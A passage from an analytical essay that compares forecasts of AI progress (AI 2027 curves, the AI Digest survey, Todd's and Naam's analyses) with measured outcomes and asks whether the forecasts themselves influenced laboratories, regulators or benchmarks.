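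Other parts of the shortfall came from errors and revisions in the forecasters' own figures, not from slow progress. The 80% time horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve, but they had drawn that curve incorrectly. It moved at 1.04 times the pace of the curve from a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's speed. AI's contribution to software research seemed to grow slowly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start of 2025. To find out whether the scenario changed anything, a researcher would need laboratories' dated training plans from before and after April 2025. Those plans might also show that the scenario encouraged a race, in which case the original forecast was further from the underlying trend than the 65% figure indicates.

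The group's later model erred in the other direction. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI below 4%. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's report. The August forecast can't have caused most of this acceleration, because the change METR measured began in October 2025.

One surprise at odds of 1 in 25 doesn't prove a model wrong, but other evidence suggests the trend was at fault. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August update moved it to November 2027. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly, although this group had moved its dates later during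 2025. Others were surprised too. The blog thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Measurement error may also explain much of the miss, because the 1.7 figure is inferred. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is 1.72, but it is only 1.45 if AI accounts for half. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer without the evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics question METR's independence, since its access depends on the company. The redacted analysis and a similar investigation at another laboratory would narrow the range.

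The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so judges should prepare now for the claim that a slowdown delayed its arrival. Anthropic's six-week delay could explain an arrival as late as mid-February 2028. A later arrival would count as a miss unless somebody imposed a longer slowdown.

### A response that forecasters expected but did not see

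In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
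| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

When predicting Cybench scores, many forecasters who explained their answers thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. They overestimated this response. Anyone who adjusts a forecast for its readers' reactions can make the same mistake. We know about this error only because some forecasters wrote down their reasons in advance.

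The revenue forecast was too low by 0.93 doublings. The survey showed respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw, this measurement error accounts for 0.45 doublings, nearly half of the miss, and underestimated growth accounts for the other 0.48. The survey is unlikely to have affected revenue, since it reached people mainly through X and a newsletter. Evidence that customers or investors had used its results would change that judgement.

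### Forecasters who were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

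Todd includes his own misses, such as his forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On the scale he now prefers, going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%.

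Restraint cannot explain why these forecasts were too low, because it would have slowed progress. Low forecasts could in theory have reassured regulators and kept them from acting. With k = −0.5, publishing a forecast of 5 instead of 7 raises the average outcome from 6.5 to 7.5. But there is no sign that a forecasting panel dissuaded any government from restricting AI in 2025. Officials' draft rules and the forecasts they cited would show whether this happened.

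The company leaders' better record is harder to interpret, because they help bring about what they predict. A chief executive who expects a capability within a year can hire people and buy chips to build it. Researchers could compare leaders' accuracy on things they control, such as release dates, with their accuracy on things they don't, such as rivals' results. If leaders do better than other forecasters only on things they control, much of their success comes from planning.

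Counting each miss separately also overstates the evidence. Revenue and scores on FrontierMath and coding benchmarks all rose faster than expected in the same period, probably for overlapping reasons. A forecaster who misjudged the common trend would miss on all of them, so ten such misses may be little more informative than one.

### Benchmark forecasts and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that influential forecasts greatly overstate AI's abilities. Using data from inside two companies, he estimates the length of real tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* curve overestimated task length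 by a factor of more than 100.

Naam and Todd can both be right because they score different things. Todd mostly asks whether benchmarks and revenue rose as fast as people predicted, while Naam asks whether benchmark results describe ordinary work. METR had expected part of the gap between the benchmark estimates and the companies' data, because someone who knows a project can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders METR timed. A factor of ten accounts for 3.3 of the roughly five doublings in that gap.

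A constant gap would delay useful AI but not stop it. At three doublings a year, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, based on the slow growth in OpenAI's data from June to October. This claim seriously challenges forecasts of automated research, but four months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its methods between its two reports. Staff may also have given AI harder tasks as it improved, which would hide some of the progress.

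A slowdown in response to forecasts can't explain the gap, because it would hold back the same models on both measures. Forecasts could widen the gap only indirectly, through Goodhart's law. Tests on tasks that no lab has seen would help detect this. To show whether the gap is growing, OpenAI and Google would need to publish success rates over time for a fixed mix of real work, but Google has so far released figures for only one period.
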